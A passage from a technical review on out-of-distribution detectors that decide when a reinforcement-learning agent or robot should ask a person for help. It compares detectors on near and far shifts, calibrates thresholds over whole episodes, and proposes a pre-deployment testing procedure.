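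Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) came closest to a near-and-far test in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. They ran two detectors on minor and severe versions of the same faults in two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a robot arm. The faults changed the strength of the agent's actions, added noise or a constant offset to them, altered body mass, or applied an outside force.

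One detector, PEDM, predicts the next state from the current state and action, and scores the prediction error. The other, DEXTER, computes statistics such as peaks and autocorrelations over the last ten states. It then scores them with isolation forests, which measure how easily random splits separate a point from the rest of the data. The averages over the ten combinations of fault and task are:

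| Detector | Minor faults: AUROC | Severe faults: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 64.6% | 92.8% |
| DEXTER | 74.0% | 65.1% |

DEXTER ranks first in nine of the ten comparisons on minor faults, and PEDM ranks first in nine of the ten on severe faults. The ranking reverses in eight of the ten combinations, the clearest reversal in the studies of agents. Nasvytis and colleagues expected this because DEXTER needs a window of steps before it can compute its statistics. That explains why DEXTER is slow, but it doesn't obviously explain why it does worse on severe faults than on minor ones. A severe fault may end some episodes before the window contains much evidence.

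The type of fault matters as well as its severity. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated lunar lander. Several detectors easily found disturbed observations and sudden changes of regime, but delayed observations and changes in how actions affect the lander remained difficult to detect.

None of these studies compares logit-based scores with Mahalanobis distance on both near and far shifts using the same agent. Any advice on which of the two should decide when an agent asks for help is therefore inferred from results on classifiers.

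### The break-even point

SwinV2-B, one of the ImageNet classifiers in the 44-network comparison by Müller and Hein, can show how such a choice works. Suppose that a share $p$ of the novel inputs resemble SSB-hard, a near dataset, and that the rest resemble iNaturalist, a far one. With each threshold set at 5% false alarms, the overall miss rates in percent are

$$\text{energy: } 13.9 + 33.9p \qquad \text{Mahalanobis: } 3.5 + 77.9p \qquad \text{normalised Mahalanobis: } 1.6 + 60.4p$$

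Energy misses fewer inputs than plain Mahalanobis distance once $p$ exceeds $10.4/44.0$, or about 24%. Against the normalised version, the break-even point rises to about 46%. It also depends on the datasets that stand for near and far:

| Near and far datasets | Energy beats plain Mahalanobis when $p$ exceeds | Energy beats normalised Mahalanobis when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard and iNaturalist | 24% | 46% |
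| SSB-hard and OpenImage-O | 8% | 54% |
| SSB-hard and Textures | 22% | 61% |
| NINCO and iNaturalist | 34% | Never |
| NINCO and OpenImage-O | 13% | Never |
| NINCO and Textures | 32% | Never |

When NINCO is the near dataset, normalised Mahalanobis distance performs best at every $p$. NINCO is the cleaner of the two near datasets because many SSB-hard images show known objects. The normalised version is therefore the better choice for a user of this network who doesn't know $p$, unless near inputs clearly dominate.

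The calculation so far treats all misses as equally bad. A warehouse robot that fails to notice a new kind of parcel might drop it, while one that fails to notice a broken camera might drive into someone. Let $H$ be the harm of a near miss divided by the harm of a far miss. Energy then causes less expected harm than plain Mahalanobis distance when

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,H > \frac{13.9-3.5}{81.4-47.8} \approx 0.31$$

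For the normalised version, the right-hand side is about 0.87. With SSB-hard and iNaturalist, the break-even points become:

| Harm of a near miss compared with a far miss | Against plain Mahalanobis | Against normalised Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 76% | 90% |
| Equal | 24% | 46% |
| Ten times | 3% | 8% |

A tenfold difference in harm can thus outweigh a large uncertainty about $p$. Because all three scores have the same false-alarm rate, the burden of a needless request affects where to set the threshold but not which score to choose.

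iNaturalist is a poor stand-in for a broken camera, since plain Mahalanobis distance on this network failed most of the tests with blank and noisy images. A user who worries about camera faults needs a miss rate measured on camera faults.

### A gate with two detectors

The gate can also run both energy and normalised Mahalanobis distance, and have the agent ask for help if either score exceeds its threshold. As with energy and ViM, this keeps the miss rate on each dataset at or below that of the better score, but it can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 10%.

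A fair comparison would retune both thresholds so that the combined rate is 5% again. One way is to allow each score 2.5%, in line with the multiple-testing rules for combined scores. Müller and Hein's table gives miss rates only at 5%, so the result has to be estimated. The last row of the next table assumes that each score follows a normal distribution with the same spread for known and novel inputs:

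| Gate | SSB-hard missed | iNaturalist missed | Half of each | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 47.8% | 13.9% | 30.9% | 5% |
| Normalised Mahalanobis | 62.0% | 1.6% | 31.8% | 5% |
| Either, thresholds unchanged | 30–48% | 0.2–1.6% | 15–25% | 5–10% |
| Either, 2.5% each (estimate) | 44–60% | 1–3% | 22–32% | At most 5% |

The lower miss rates apply if the two scores miss inputs independently, and the higher ones apply if the better score catches everything the other does. With unchanged thresholds, the gate looks much better than either score alone. After retuning, its advantage could be about 9 points or nothing. Anyone with the individual scores could find out which in minutes by counting how often the two agree on the same inputs.

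An agent with two scores can also have more than two responses. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) describes a robot controller that acts on familiar inputs, reasons further about partly novel ones and abstains on the rest. A similar gate could run a slower planner when one score is high and call a person only when both are high or one is extreme. This would reduce calls, but the planner would have to handle novel inputs that only one score detects.

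### From single decisions to whole episodes

A classifier's false-alarm rate applies to one image, but an agent decides whether to ask for help at every step. At 5% per step, an agent makes about five needless requests for help in 100 normal steps. If the steps were independent, the chance of finishing those steps without one would be $0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%$. To raise that chance to 95%, the rate per step would have to fall to about 0.05%, and the detector would then miss many more novel inputs.

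Most of the requests would also be unnecessary. Suppose one step in 1,000 is novel and the gate catches 80% of novel steps. In 100,000 steps it raises 80 useful alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.6% of requests concern novel steps. People will soon stop taking the requests seriously.

Successive steps are seldom independent, because a camera's view changes little between them. With a 5% false-alarm rate per step, 100 steps still produce five false alarms on average, but the alarms arrive in bursts. If scores stayed the same for ten steps at a time, 100 steps would contain only ten independent scores, and the chance of no false alarm would be $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$. The threshold should therefore be set using whole episodes rather than individual steps.

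Xu and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. They average the scores of some successful runs at each time step, which gives a normal curve for the task.
2. For each of a second set of successful runs, they find the largest amount by which the score rises above this curve.
3. They place the threshold above the curve by a margin that 95% of the second set never exceed.

The false-alarm rate is then about 5% for the whole run. The margin can also be wider during stages of a task in which the scores normally fluctuate.

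Limiting false alarms per episode takes more data than you might expect from the number of steps. A 5% limit requires at least 19 calibration episodes, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest score among them. With 100 episodes of 100 steps, the threshold depends on the five most unusual episodes, even though there are 10,000 steps.

Correlated steps can also distort the calibration. If the reference data contain other frames from the same run, every frame has a near-identical neighbour and its distance is unrealistically small. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a Mahalanobis monitor that avoids this by comparing each run only with other runs.

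Nasvytis and colleagues use a method that accumulates weak evidence, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. If $A_t$ is the novelty score at step $t$ and $\bar A$ its normal average, then

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar A)$$

and the alarm sounds when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose the normal average is 0.40 and the threshold is 1.0. A single spike to 0.80 adds only 0.40 and causes no alarm. A fault that raises every score to 0.45 adds 0.05 per step and causes an alarm after 21 steps, although no single score looks unusual.

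With this rule, the detector with the higher AUROC did not always raise the alarm sooner. For three of the severe robot-arm faults, PEDM had AUROCs of 95% to 98% but took more than 190 steps to raise the alarm, nearly the whole episode. DEXTER had AUROCs of only 66% to 69% but raised the alarm after 53 to 66 steps. Some of DEXTER's alarms may have been false, because the procedure for setting the threshold, as printed, leaves out the reset to zero. This omission would make the threshold too low and raise the false-alarm rate above the intended 1%.

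### Shifts that the agent causes

Each action affects what the agent sees next, so a small mistake can take it to an unfamiliar state, where it is more likely to make another. High novelty scores may then result from the first mistake, as at the right-hand wall in CoinRun, and come too late to prevent it. If the agent needs to ask for help before an irreversible step, the detector's score must respond to whatever caused that mistake.

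Help can also cause a shift because, as Danesh and colleagues point out, the expert's interventions are new to the agent. An expert may take a robot along a route it would never have chosen and hand back control in a state it has never visited. The novelty score would then stay high and the gate would trigger another request, even if the expert had solved the original problem. Calibration runs should therefore include some handovers.

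Scores that drift during a run also complicate evaluation. A lander's scores may rise without any fault as it nears the ground, because the training data contain fewer such states. If a test introduces a fault halfway down and compares the scores before and after, even a fault with no effect will seem detectable. Mittag and colleagues therefore compare each faulty run with clean runs at the same time step. In their new scenarios, Nasvytis and colleagues label the steps before a fault as normal and those after it as anomalous, so drift could have affected their results there.

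### Novel inputs and wrong actions

A user usually wants the agent to ask for help when it is about to fail, and a novelty score detects something else. Xu and colleagues list how often their robots succeeded under normal and shifted conditions:

| Task | Normal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Move a can (simulated) | 98% | 84% |
| Pass a hammer between arms (simulated) | 85% | 63% |
| Assemble a frame (simulated) | 77% | 53% |
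| Fold a towel (real) | 96% | 58% |
| Clean up a spill (real) | 82% | 52% |

(The simulated robots and the towel-folding robot use one kind of learned controller, and the robot cleaning the spill uses another.)

A detector with an AUROC of 100% for novelty can still be mediocre at deciding when an agent should ask for help. On the frame task, with equal numbers of normal and shifted runs, a perfect novelty detector would flag every shifted run and no normal one. It would catch only 67% of the failures, because the others happen under normal conditions, and it would interrupt 41% of the runs that would have succeeded.

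On the real robots, thresholds set on normal runs often produced far too many alarms after the shift. With some scores, nearly every run triggered an alarm, including successful runs. Xu and colleagues note that many of those successes were slow or jerky, and suggest perhaps counting them as failures. Thresholds set on successful runs from the new conditions worked better, but a user who has such runs already knows about the shift.

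One remedy is to change which states count as familiar. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) describes a gate that uses Mahalanobis distance to decide when a fast controller should hand over to a slower planner. The basic version counts every state the fast controller visited as familiar. The other version counts a state only if the fast controller earned at least as much reward there as the planner did at the same time step. This keeps the gate from treating a state as safe when the agent has often failed there.

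In the basic version, the default threshold is the median score on held-out runs, so the gate would flag about half of all normal states. That would be absurd if each request went to a person, but it may be reasonable when the only cost is extra computation. In general, asking is worthwhile when

$$P(\text{mistake}) \times \text{harm of the mistake} > \text{cost of asking}$$

provided the helper gets it right. If a mistake is 50 times as costly as a request, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 2%. A novelty score doesn't give that probability directly. To estimate it, the user has to record how often the agent fails at different scores, on several kinds of shift.

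### Testing detectors before deployment

No published ranking can settle which detector a particular agent should use. The following test is feasible for most teams:

1. **List the plausible shifts.** For a warehouse robot, these might be new parcels, new shelving, changed lighting, a dirty or broken camera, and a worn motor. Note how harmful a miss would be in each case and roughly how often each shift is likely.
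2. **Prepare near and far examples of each.** A near camera fault might be a smudge, and a far one a black image. Choose them before running any detector, as *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends, because otherwise the choice may favour one detector. Nasvytis and colleagues graded their noise by how much reward the agent lost (about 1%, 25% or 50%), which requires no novelty score.
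3. **Set the threshold on the deployment's own normal data.** Use complete episodes that played no part in fitting the detector. Include the ordinary changes that the agent should accept, such as different times of day, and some episodes with handovers. Fix the acceptable number of needless requests per episode in advance.
4. **Compare all detectors at the same request rate.** Include normalised Mahalanobis distance, a logit-based score if the agent has logits, a gate that combines the two, and random asking. A detector that can't beat random asking isn't worth installing.
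5. **Report near and far results separately for each shift.** For each, give the miss rate, the delay before the alarm and the share of the agent's mistakes that the gate prevented. Then weight the results by likelihood and harm.
6. **Keep a few kinds of shift for a final check.** A detector chosen on smudged cameras and new parcels may owe its lead to those examples. Shifts that had no influence on the choice give a better idea of how it will handle something nobody listed.

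The number of test episodes limits what such a test can show. A detector that catches all 60 faulty episodes in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 5%. For rare but dangerous faults, 60 separate recordings may be hard to obtain, and simulated ones may be too clean.

When a team can't record real faults, it can simulate an agent that needs help. Danesh and colleagues trained a deliberately weak agent on part of the training tasks, let the fully trained agent act as its expert, and chose each gate's threshold by how well the pair performed. Gates chosen this way had the best result in 14 of their 19 environments. To use this method, a team needs a rough idea of how badly the real agent will do after the shift. Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable weak agent.
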